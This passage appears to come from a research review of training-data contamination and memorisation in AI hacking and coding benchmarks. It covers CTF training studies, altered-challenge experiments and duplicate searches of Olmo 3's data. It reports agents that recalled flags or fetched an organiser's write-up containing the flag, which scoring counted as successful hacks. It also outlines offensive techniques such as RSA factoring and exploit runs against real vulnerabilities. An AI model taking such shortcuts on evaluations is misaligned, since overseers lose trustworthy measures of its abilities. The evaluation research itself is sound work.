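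| Test set | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF, high-school level (91 challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench, university level (192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench, professional level (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The overall gains are 11.4 and 9.9 percentage points, or 37 and 32 more challenges. The rise on Cybench is only five challenges, though it looks large.

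The studies differ in how they kept test answers out of the training data. Cyber-Zero removed every write-up from any competition that had supplied test challenges. This rule is fairly strict because it also excludes the same organisers' other challenges from that event. CTF-Dojo removed individual challenges that were also in the test sets, three of them by hand. Neither rule excludes a write-up from an unrelated competition that explains the same trick, so semantic duplicates may remain.

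CTF-Dojo also gives a rough idea of how much a challenge's own write-up can help. The team had matching write-ups for 150 of the 658 challenges and put them in the prompt with the flags deleted. Across all 658 challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, or about 67 more solved, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 30.4% to 33.9%, or about 23 more. DeepSeek-V3, the weaker model, gained little even from the right solution. A write-up of a merely similar challenge would presumably have helped both models less.

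When collecting training data, the researchers used such hints to get more successful runs, then deleted the hint text. They checked a fifth of the trajectories by hand to make sure the agent's reasoning did not repeat the hints. But the hints could still have influenced which commands the agent ran, so the trained model may have learned from the write-ups indirectly.

### Knowing a technique and recognising where it applies

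Ji and colleagues tested whether models already knew what the write-ups teach. They had GPT-4 read 1,084 write-ups and extract pieces of technical knowledge, each made up of a situation, a method of attack and an example. From these pieces they made CTFKnow, a set of 1,996 multiple-choice questions and 1,996 open-ended questions on the same material.

GPT-4o answered 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 50.7% of the open-ended ones. The best model on the open-ended questions, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 51.9%. The gap suggests that these models had often learned a technique without learning when to use it, although multiple-choice questions are also easier because a model can eliminate wrong answers or guess. That interpretation fits the experiment with kernel patches, where a precedent in the prompt made a large difference.

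The team then built CTFAgent, which looks up relevant knowledge while it works. When the agent opens a challenge's code, the system compares the code with vulnerable code from old write-ups and returns the two closest pieces of knowledge. When the agent proposes an attack, the system searches again for instructions on carrying it out. For the challenge "puffin", the system first returned a note on overflows and then an example of an input that causes one.

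CTFAgent also has better tools, including a stronger program for turning compiled code back into readable code and a way to exchange messages with a server one line at a time. Ji and colleagues tested the two additions separately, using GPT-4 Turbo.

| Version | InterCode-CTF, solved of 100 | NYU CTF Bench, solved of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agents | 39 | 8 |
| Better tools only | 59 | 13 |
| Knowledge retrieval only | 61 | 8 |
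| Both | 73 | 18 |

Adding retrieval to the better tools let the agent solve 14 more challenges on the easier set and 5 more on the harder one. On the harder set, retrieval with the old tools did no better than the earlier agent, probably because knowing the right attack helps little if the agent can't carry it out.

This experiment has the weakest protection against overlap. The write-ups came from more than 700 competitions over five years. The team selected them by length, images, links and whether they included a description, but no rule excluded picoCTF or CSAW, the sources of the two test sets. CTFAgent may therefore have retrieved notes on some of the challenges it was trying to solve.

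This objection applies less to CTFAgent's result in picoCTF 2024, because the challenges were new that year. CTFAgent solved 19 of 46, compared with 12 for an earlier agent, and ranked in the top 23.6% of nearly 7,000 teams. But the researchers did not test CTFAgent without retrieval on these challenges, so its better tools could account for the whole improvement over the earlier agent.

### What explains the gains

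Old write-ups could have improved these scores because the test challenges reuse their techniques, because the models learned better working habits, or because the material still contained some test challenges in another form.

Habits probably explain a good part of the gains from training. A model trained on CTF-Dojo's trajectories, which came from 274 challenges, solved 103 of the 323 test challenges, while one trained on Cyber-Zero's, which came from a collection of 4,610, solved 108. If broad coverage of techniques had been the main benefit, the larger collection should have produced a bigger lead. In another comparison, a smaller Qwen3 model solved 5.7% of NYU CTF Bench after training on one trajectory per write-up and 9.9% after training on three. The extra trajectories gave the model more practice but came from the same write-ups.

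One model that specialised in repairing software solved none of the test challenges before Cyber-Zero training because it failed to follow basic instructions. After the training, it solved 16.7%. Much of that gain must have come from simply learning to operate as an agent in this setting.

There is also some evidence for reused techniques. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, it solved 58.2% of InterCode-CTF, slightly less than without training. When they trained it on all of the challenges, it solved 73.6%, but the full set also had about ten times as many trajectories. CTFAgent's retrieval is a cleaner test in one respect, because the model was not trained and could not have picked up new habits that way. But some of the notes it retrieved contain commands as well as ideas, and some may have described the test challenges themselves.

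Techniques and habits are hard to separate anyway. Qwen3's original training data probably included many of these public write-ups. The new trajectories may have taught it to apply techniques it had already partly learned, which would fit the results from CTFKnow.

Researchers could separate the explanations with a few more experiments:

- To measure reused techniques, they could remove every write-up about one technique, such as RSA with smooth primes, and replace it with material on others. The score should then fall mainly on challenges that need that technique.
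- To measure habits, they could train on the same number of trajectories from challenges whose techniques never occur in the test set. Any remaining gain would come from better use of tools, persistence and the like.
- To look for leftover duplicates, they could find the closest write-up to each test challenge and report the gain separately for challenges without a close match.
- For a system like CTFAgent, they could retrieve notes on unrelated techniques, to check that the content of the notes matters and not just the extra text.

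Changing a challenge's code while keeping its solution, as the Evolve-CTF experiments do, would help detect answers that depend on superficial details. It would not show whether a model reused a technique or relied on general skill, since both would still work on the changed version.

### What transcripts reveal about a solved challenge

All these studies count a challenge as solved if the agent submits the right flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues examined how agents had obtained the flag. They collected 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 240 challenges from four public benchmarks.

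The CTF-Abacus system puts each agent's commands and the computer's responses in order. It finds where the flag first appeared and uses a language model to decide whether the agent had attacked the target before that. If the flag appeared only in the agent's own reasoning, people checked whether the agent had worked it out or remembered it. Security researchers reviewed a sample of the automatic verdicts and agreed with about nine in ten.

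The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Without either | 16.2% |

The last group contains 171 flags. In 151 cases, the flag was exposed in the challenge environment and the agent found it without a demonstrated attack. Only 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. Human reviewers classified 9 of those 17 as recalled, which is less than 1% of all recovered flags.

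In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro recalled a flag. The challenge required a program that the agent could not download, and it found only empty files when it searched the computer. It then described the challenge as well known and stated the correct flag. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the website with the exposed code history, so it went to the organisers' public repository and found a write-up containing the flag. Ordinary scoring counts both attempts as successful hacks.

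Milner and colleagues found no quick way to spot such cases. A simple detector based on the command that produced the flag classed 28% of the flags obtained by attack and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one challenge and reveal an exposed flag in another, so the reviewer has to follow the whole sequence of commands.

Recalled flags were rare even though these challenges were older and public, so models had ample opportunity to memorise them. If contamination contributed to the gap in *CTFusion*, it was therefore probably more through remembered methods than memorised flags, although *CTFusion* tested different models and mostly different challenges.

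A transcript is much less useful for detecting a remembered method. Suppose a model has read a write-up on smooth primes and then, in a new RSA challenge, computes the greatest common divisor, factors N and decrypts the flag. CTF-Abacus would rightly record an executed attack, but the record would look much the same if the model had worked out the method itself. The 72.9% is therefore the share of flags that the agent demonstrably obtained by executing an attack, and an unknown part of that work followed published solutions.

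Some transcripts suggest that an agent is recalling an old solution, for example when it names an older challenge or runs a complete solution script before examining the files. But an experienced player who recognises a smooth prime would also go straight to the answer. Evaluators can at least use the transcript to identify which technique to search for in older write-ups.

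## Experiments that change a challenge's surface and keep its solution

When Lee and colleagues compared archived challenges with live ones, they could not match the two groups for difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a challenge with copies that have different names, layout or wording but the same vulnerability and solution. If a model solved the original because it recognised the code, it should do worse on the copies.

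An altered copy can also take more effort to read, so a lower score has two possible causes:

fall in score = loss from not recognising the challenge + loss from extra work

The experiment measures only the sum of the two losses. If the score barely falls, both are probably small, but a large fall could come entirely from the extra work.

### How Evolve-CTF rewrites a program

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment of this kind on hacking challenges. The team's tool, Evolve-CTF, takes a challenge written in Python, produces 23 altered versions and checks that the known solution still works on each.

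This invented program disguises a text by moving each character forward by its position:

```python
def encrypt(text):
    out = ""
    for i, ch in enumerate(text):
        out += chr(ord(ch) + i)
    return out
```

Python counts from 0, so "flag" becomes "fmcj", and the solution is to move each character back. One of the real challenges, Dynastic, works in much the same way. After renaming, the program might look like this:

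```python
def buffer(queue):
    node = ""
    for cache, stack in enumerate(queue):
        node += chr(ord(stack) + cache)
    return node
```

Four other steps insert loops, conditions, functions or comments that have no effect. The real insertions are far more convoluted than the examples in the table below, because Evolve-CTF nests them, hides the fact that they never run, and reuses the challenge's own variable names inside them. Another step mixes all four kinds but uses less of each, so the program ends up about as long as it does with a single kind. Finally, a third-party tool, PyObfuscator, renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code, which makes the program very hard to read.

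Honarvar's team made 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 challenges, 14 from InterCode-CTF and 2 from Cybench. The versions cover all 2 × 6 × 2 combinations of names (changed or not), insertion (one of the five kinds or none) and obfuscation (applied or not). The team tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and tested four of them again with more reasoning, for 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, for a total of 24,960 runs. A run ended after three wrong flags or 200,000 tokens.

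| Change to the code | Simplified example | Success with original names | Success after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments | `# sort the list before printing` | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditions | `if len(text) < 0: out = ""` | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions | `def encode(t): return t[::-1]` | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops | `for k in range(5, 5): out += "x"` | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four insertions | | 64.0% | 55.7% |
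| Obfuscator | `exec(decompress(...))` | 28.4% | 27.1% |

When the team applied the obfuscator after an insertion step, success was between 22.9% and 28.8%. Extra reasoning made little difference overall.

### What robustness to renaming shows

Renaming alone lowered success by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The models also used their tools about as often as before (4,535 calls, compared with 4,440). If the models had needed the original names to recall a solution, success and tool use should both have changed much more.

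Names are only part of a challenge's surface. Evolve-CTF rewrites the source code but not the task description, and it can't rename functions that belong to Python or its libraries. In one transcript, DeepSeek V3.2 found the important lines of a renamed and padded program by searching for standard functions that convert between bytes and numbers.

The flag also stays the same, so a model that recognised the challenge from its description and had memorised the flag could submit it for any version. The low scores after obfuscation suggest this seldom happened.

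None of this shows that the technique was new to the models. A model that learned from an old write-up how to undo such a shift can do it whatever the variables are called.

The same objection applies to *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), which measures memorisation in code models by how much their results change when the prompt is slightly altered. It reports unexpectedly little memorisation on CVE-Fixes, a collection of real vulnerability fixes, and presents this as evidence of generalisation. But a model that has memorised a fix well should still produce it when the prompt changes slightly.

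### Why combined insertions and obfuscation lowered the score

The four kinds of insertion lowered success by 1.0, 2.9, 3.7 and 9.5 points when used separately, a total of 17.1. Combined, they lowered it by 34.0 points, even though the mixture contained less of each. Renaming, which had been harmless before, lowered success by a further 8.3 points after the combined insertions and 7.3 after the loops. Perhaps meaningful names help a model tell the real code from the padding, which would be useful even in a program it had never seen.

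Most of the evidence suggests that the changes gave the models extra work. Honarvar and colleagues found that 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. With the combined insertions, tool calls nearly doubled to 8,776. The models made 1,786 calls to the text-search program grep, which was not among their ten most-used tools on the original challenges.

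Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at an obfuscated RSA challenge, Primary Knowledge, show how much can depend on a small mistake. Both times the model quickly saw that the code was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it. In one attempt the script worked and the rest was fairly easy. In the other, the script had a syntax error, and the model tried several other approaches before it unpacked the code. By then it had too few tokens left to finish.

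Planted distractions can also add work without changing the solution. Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, added fake flags, misleading hints and decoy pages to web challenges. Agents that still found the real flag typically needed about 20 more turns. (The paper calls this "task contamination", but it has nothing to do with training data.)

A model that runs out of tokens on a rewritten challenge may still have failed because it no longer recognised the program. Recognising the original could have let it skip most of the reading, which it would have to do once the code looked unfamiliar. To separate the effect of lost recognition from that of the extra work rewriting adds, researchers could rewrite challenges published after the models' cutoffs in the same way. No model could recognise those from training, so any fall in performance would come from the extra work. If performance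 fell further on older challenges of similar length and difficulty, the difference would be an estimate of how much recognition had helped.

### Which challenges the experiment used

Honarvar's team wanted challenges that models could already solve, since making an unsolved challenge harder would reveal nothing. Among challenges with a Python solution, earlier models reliably solved 19 of 20 from InterCode-CTF but only 2 of 18 from Cybench. The team then dropped five InterCode challenges for technical reasons.

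This was sensible, but it left mostly easy challenges. Milner and colleagues, who studied different models, found that agents used a median of 2.5 techniques on InterCode challenges and 9 on Cybench. A model that no longer recognizes an easy challenge can often still solve it from scratch, so the high scores after renaming may not carry over to harder challenges.

Three of the 16 challenges are trivial. The player only has to run the supplied program, sometimes with a password or a file, and it prints the flag. Obfuscation makes no difference because nobody has to read the code, and nearly all the models solved every version. If the models solved these three every time, their success on the other 13 can be worked out from the overall rates:

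| Version | All 16 challenges | The other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| All four insertions | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| All four insertions, renamed | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Obfuscator | 28.4% | 11.9% |

The obfuscator was therefore much more effective than the headline figure suggests.

Five of those 13 also have the same solution: working out a password from a check in the program, or removing the check. The experiment therefore covers fewer than 16 distinct problems, and its confidence intervals probably understate how much the results would vary with a different selection of challenges.

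### Changing only the title or description

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reverse-engineering challenges, in which players usually have to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. They gave each challenge a new title or a reworded description and kept the program the same. Evolve-CTF leaves titles and descriptions unchanged.

On picoCTF challenges, success rates fell by at most 5 percentage points. On the harder NYU CTF challenges, they fell by 7.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 with either change, by 12.5 to 18.8 points for OpenAI's Codex model, and by 25 to 30 points for GPT-5.

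Chance could explain the larger falls, even though they look like evidence of recognition. The team retested each model only on challenges it had solved in a single earlier attempt, so the starting rate was always 100%. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 20 challenges and a 15% chance of solving each of 40 others. On average, it solves 24 the first time. If it tries those 24 again unchanged, it solves about 17, or 71%, a fall of 29 points. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance, but the team didn't do this.

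In another test, the models had to produce the flags from the descriptions alone, without any files or tools. Opus 4.7 produced the complete flag for 2 of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). No model produced a complete flag for an NYU challenge. The models therefore recalled complete flags only for the challenges where a new title or description had the least effect. If performance had fallen because the models no longer recognized the challenges, one would expect the opposite.

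Removing the information needed to solve a task tests recall more directly than rewording the task does. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025) gave five models a programming exercise cut off after "Given a signed 32-bit integ". All five wrote a solution to "Reverse Integer", a well-known exercise that begins this way. The fragment does not say what the program should do, so the models must have recognised the exercise.

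### Keeping the surface and changing the solution

The opposite experiment would keep a challenge's familiar description, names and layout but change its solution. A model that relied on appearance would try the old solution and fail.

The toy RSA challenge from the previous section could be altered in this way. Its public number N was 1,457, and an old script factored it by computing the greatest common divisor of 2³⁰ − 1 and N. If the author changes N to 2,773 and leaves everything else alone, the script returns 1, which is useless. But the new N is the product of two primes that are close together, so another textbook method works. The player looks for a whole number a, just above the square root of N, for which a² − N is itself a square, b². Then

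N = a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b)

Here 53² − 2,773 = 36 = 6², so N = 47 × 59. The two versions look almost identical, and neither method is obscure, but a player has to examine N to know which method applies.

No published experiment appears to have changed a hacking challenge's surface while keeping its solution. The nearest is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to turn known vulnerabilities in real software into working exploits. The researchers first switched off some standard defences, then retried the successful cases with the defences on. One defence places code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attack that relied on knowing an address no longer works. The program and the bug stay the same, but the agent often needs another technique.

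Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. One of the exploits GPT-5.4 no longer achieved was for a V8 bug reported after the model's training cutoff, so success on a post-cutoff bug can depend heavily on which defences the evaluator leaves on.

These drops in success rate are weak evidence about whether the agents relied on memory, because the defences are meant to make attacks harder and may make some impossible. As in *Reveree*, only the successes were retested, which also lowers the rate by chance. At least some of the methods agents used to get past the defences were already known, so a changed task did not always require a new technique.

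Experiments on ordinary programming come closer to the right design. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of logic in the reference solution to each of 1,518 exercises, then adjusted the description to match, keeping as much of the wording as possible. Four programmers judged most of the new exercises about as hard as the old ones (91% in the easier collection, MBPP+, and 79% in the harder one, BigCodeBench). As a control, the team reworded the original exercises without changing the task.

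| Collection | Average relative fall in accuracy, same task reworded | Average relative fall in accuracy, similar wording but different task |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

On BigCodeBench, for example, Llama 4 Maverick solved 48.6% of the original exercises and about 29% of the altered ones. Rewording alone can't explain a drop that large. The models did much worse when an exercise looked familiar but needed a different answer. A test like Evolve-CTF can't detect this effect.

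Memory is still only one possible reason for the fall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish whether an exercise was in the training data, and that the models may have been bad at adapting to the change. Maverick's answers to the altered BigCodeBench exercises had an average similarity of only 0.24 to the original solutions, on a scale from 0 to 1. That doesn't look like wholesale copying, although two programs that do the same thing can be written very differently. The study also covers only open models that are now old, and on MBPP+ the fall tended to shrink as models got larger.

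Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, ran both kinds of experiment on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models had to write tests that a given program would pass. The researchers kept only programs for which every test passed, altered them, and had the models write new tests. Of these new tests, 79% passed when the alteration changed only the code's appearance, and 66.5% passed when it changed the code's behaviour, usually through a one-line edit. Some of the fall from 100% is again due to selection, so the gap of about 12 points between the two results is a better guide to the effect of changing the behaviour.

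In one case, a program counted the distinct strings in a list. The researchers changed it to skip the last string, but GPT-5.2 still wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected answer of 10, when the altered program gives 9. Of the 23,977 tests that failed on programs with changed behaviour, more than 99% passed on the original versions.

Haroon and colleagues think the models were relying on programs they had seen in training. But someone who had never seen the program could also overlook a one-character edit or take it for a mistake. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports that slightly altering reasoning problems cut average scores by more than half. It raises the same concern that models may read a deliberate change as a typo and answer the usual question.

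The typo problem should matter less in a hacking challenge, because the program runs as written and the old solution fails visibly. But an agent can also see the old solution fail and switch to another, so its final score might not show that it first relied on the challenge's appearance. Evaluators would need to record the first attack it tried. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) counts how often a model reverts to the original program's behaviour when it reasons about an altered one, and evaluators could adapt that measure. In the RSA example, an agent that began with the greatest common divisor would count as reverting, even if it later factored N by the other method.

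## Searches of training data for near-duplicates of test items

Researchers who test a model on altered challenges infer what it remembers from how it behaves. They can check more directly by searching its training data for older items that would have taught it the solution. Spiesberger and colleagues ran a large search of this kind for programming and reasoning problems. They found close matches for most of the programming problems, and the usual filters missed nearly all of these matches. Nobody appears to have published a comparable search for exploits or CTF solutions.

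### Why outsiders can search so few models

Because most training data is private, *PentestEval* could not check whether the models had trained on its vulnerabilities, so it compared the vulnerabilities' dates with each model's training cutoff. Depending on the model, 94 to 219 of the 291 vulnerabilities were newer than the cutoff, undisclosed or without a CVE identifier.

Outsiders can still test a closed model by giving it the opening words of a test item and checking whether it completes the rest, as in the "Reverse Integer" experiment. But a model that learned from a reworded version would not complete the original, as Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

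Spiesberger's team therefore used Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. The researchers warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since outsiders can't inspect the training data of its closed competitors. If publishing training data brought only criticism, developers would have another reason to keep theirs private.

### Earlier searches

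Yang's team showed that a filter can easily miss reworded test questions. They had a language model rephrase the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on the result. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on the original exam rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. In a check on three subjects, a filter that looks for ten consecutive words in common caught none of the rephrased questions. The model's exposure to the questions was extreme, because it went through a rephrased copy of the whole exam 16 times.

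The team then searched samples of real training data. For each test item, a program found the most similar texts, and GPT-4 judged whether they were the same problem. Between 8.5% and 18.9% of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval had a reworded match in samples from three large collections.

Yang and colleagues found two arithmetic problems about people's ages that differ only in the names and numbers, and suggested that researchers debate whether such a pair counts as contamination. The same question arises when a CTF author reuses an old RSA mistake with new primes.

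Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections, the Pile and the Stack, for the solutions to HumanEval and to MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They compared both the text of the programs and their structure, ignoring variable names in the structural comparison. In the Stack, 20.8% of the MBPP solutions had a perfect match on at least one measure, compared with 3.6% in the Pile.

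StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the MBPP exercises in the tenth with the closest matches in the Stack and 22% in the tenth with the most distant. Exercises with many matches could be easier, so the researchers compared StarCoderBase with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 exercises with a perfect match in the Stack and 33.8% of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of those 104, less than its 19.6% on the whole set, and the Pile had perfect matches for just two of them. The 104 were therefore not easy in general, and StarCoderBase probably did well on them because its training data contained the matches.

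This is good evidence because it comes from ordinary training and has a built-in control for difficulty. Evaluators of hacking skills could use the same design if they had two models with different, public training data. Riddell and colleagues found few such models even for general programming.

Some of their perfect matches were false. One paired a program that counts numbers of zero or more with a program that counts numbers of zero or less. In security code, a reversed comparison can be the entire vulnerability.

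### How the search of Olmo 3 worked

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even if the two look nothing alike. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They use "shallow generalization" for cases where this training also raises scores on other items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

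They searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. A language model turned each passage, and each test item, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers that represents its content. The team measured how close two vectors a and b were by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| is the length of a. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Passages on similar subjects tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, so their similarity is close to 1.

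The team divided the training data into five datasets. For each test item, they took the most similar 0.1% of passages in each dataset and picked either the closest 100 or a random 100 of these. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each passage was a semantic duplicate of the test item, then used the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to review every pair that Flash had marked as a duplicate.

In one accepted pair, the MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any unbroken stretch of a string of zeros and ones. The problem in the matching passage is to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of numbers. If each zero counts as +1 and each one as −1, the first problem becomes the second. For example, the string 1001000 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and the stretch with the largest sum, from the second number to the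 last, adds up to 4.

A model that has learned the second problem still has to identify the conversion. Whether this counts as having the solution is debatable, because the models tested on CTFKnow had often learned a technique but failed to identify where it applied.

### How many test items had a duplicate

Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, as did 75.9% of 468 problems from the programming competition site CodeForces. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. When the researchers looked only at the single closest match, they found duplicates for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems.

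They also searched for two other benchmarks. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer. But they found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. The Olmo team has since fixed this mistake.

High similarity did not reliably identify duplicates. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, compared with fewer than 1% of pairs below about 0.35. A filter that removed everything above 0.8 would therefore discard many texts that were not duplicates and miss the duplicates with lower scores.

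To test the judge, the researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because the judge missed real duplicates and they did not search 99% of the pretraining data.

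That is reasonable for MBPP, where about 40% of the randomly selected pairs were duplicates and a few mistakes hardly matter. It is less certain for CodeForces, where the team checked up to 500 pairs per problem and confirmed 1,150 duplicates in total, or about 2.5 per problem. If the judges wrongly accepted just 0.5% of pairs, they would produce that many duplicates by mistake, and 190 labelled pairs are too few to rule out that error rate.

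The second judge should have removed many errors, but its instructions were looser than the team's definition. It accepted a training problem that gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it didn't give a full solution. Some of the 75.9% may therefore have had only a strong hint in the training data.

### Why the usual filters miss them

Developers normally decontaminate their data by searching for strings that also occur in a benchmark. Spiesberger's team applied several published filters to the pairs they had confirmed.

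| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters in a row) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 matching words in a row) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined figure for MBPP includes two methods designed for code. Neither removed more than 0.21% of the pairs when used alone.

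The filters would probably catch a larger share of duplicates in unfiltered data. Before the search, the Olmo team had used string matching, which removed many of the easy matches for any benchmark it had filtered against. But the types of duplicate found suggest that string matching would have missed most of them even in unfiltered data. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm.

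String matching is still common. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched all their training data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched, and the developers acknowledge that the method cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Many test items could also be affected even when so few documents match. The 1,150 pairs for CodeForces, for example, came from a search of hundreds of millions of passages, yet they covered three-quarters of the problems.

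Of the model releases that Spiesberger's team reviewed, only Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for meaning, without explaining how it worked.

### Whether duplicates raise scores on other items

Finding a duplicate does not prove that the model learned from it. To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each benchmark, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they had a model write a new story around the same clues, and for MBPP, they reworded the exercises and wrote new solutions.

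Each time, they also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether it had improved more broadly. For MuSR this was True Detective, another set of detective stories, and for MBPP it was HumanEval. In a further comparison, they trained the model on the most similar passages that were not duplicates.

| Further training | Half with duplicates in the training | Other half | Related benchmark |
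|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: none | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7% to 87.5% | 86.0% to 87.9% | 28.3% to 29.8% |
| MuSR: similar passages | | 65.3% to 68.6% | 25.1% to 26.7% |
| MBPP: none | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: similar passages | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

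On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned something about these mysteries in general. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the copied exercises, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised the score on the other half from 36.9% to 43.4%, but semantic duplicates did not help, and one version lowered it to 28.4%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data.

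The evidence that the improvement was shallow is weak. Olmo 3 scored only slightly above random guessing on True Detective (28% against about 24%), so the stories may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only HumanEval was both closely related and manageable for the model, and semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the score there by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP itself. The team acknowledges that its related benchmarks are imperfect.

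The comparison with similar passages also shows little about how training on close matches affects MuSR scores, because the passages closest to the MuSR mysteries had a similarity of only about 0.4 and the team found nothing like a MuSR problem among them. The MBPP result is more informative because Olmo 3's data contains many short programming exercises. Training on the passages similar to MBPP problems raised the score by only 2.4 points.

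Some of the improvement on MuSR may have come from the worked answers that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training material. Scores were four to five points lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. The model probably learned from imitating a good solver as well as from the mysteries.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Those experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally meet. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger's team estimated how common duplicates are in real data. About 40% of the passages sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates of the MBPP exercise in question, so the rate for each exercise is roughly

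0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. They then trained three models on this mixture and compared them with the same models trained on the ordinary examples alone.

After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the mixture did better on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in it. Their advantage was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the advantage on the mysteries with duplicates.

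The rate is realistic for MBPP, because exercises like finding the volume of a sphere or picking the even numbers out of a list are very common. But the team applied the rate to MuSR, which had no duplicates in Olmo 3's data, and CodeForces duplicates were also far rarer. Ten passes are also a lot. After five, Olmo 3 showed no advantage on the other mysteries, and its later lead arose partly because the model trained on ordinary examples fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

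A third mixture with 500 new mysteries that did not duplicate any test item would have been useful. If the models had improved just as much with it, the improvement would have come mostly from practice with this kind of mystery rather than from duplicates.

Either explanation matters for post-cutoff tests. The 125 other mysteries were in much the same position as vulnerabilities published after a cutoff, because the added training material contained no version of them. The models still did better on them after training on others of the same kind, and this can happen even when a test item's publication date is correct.

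### Searches of security data

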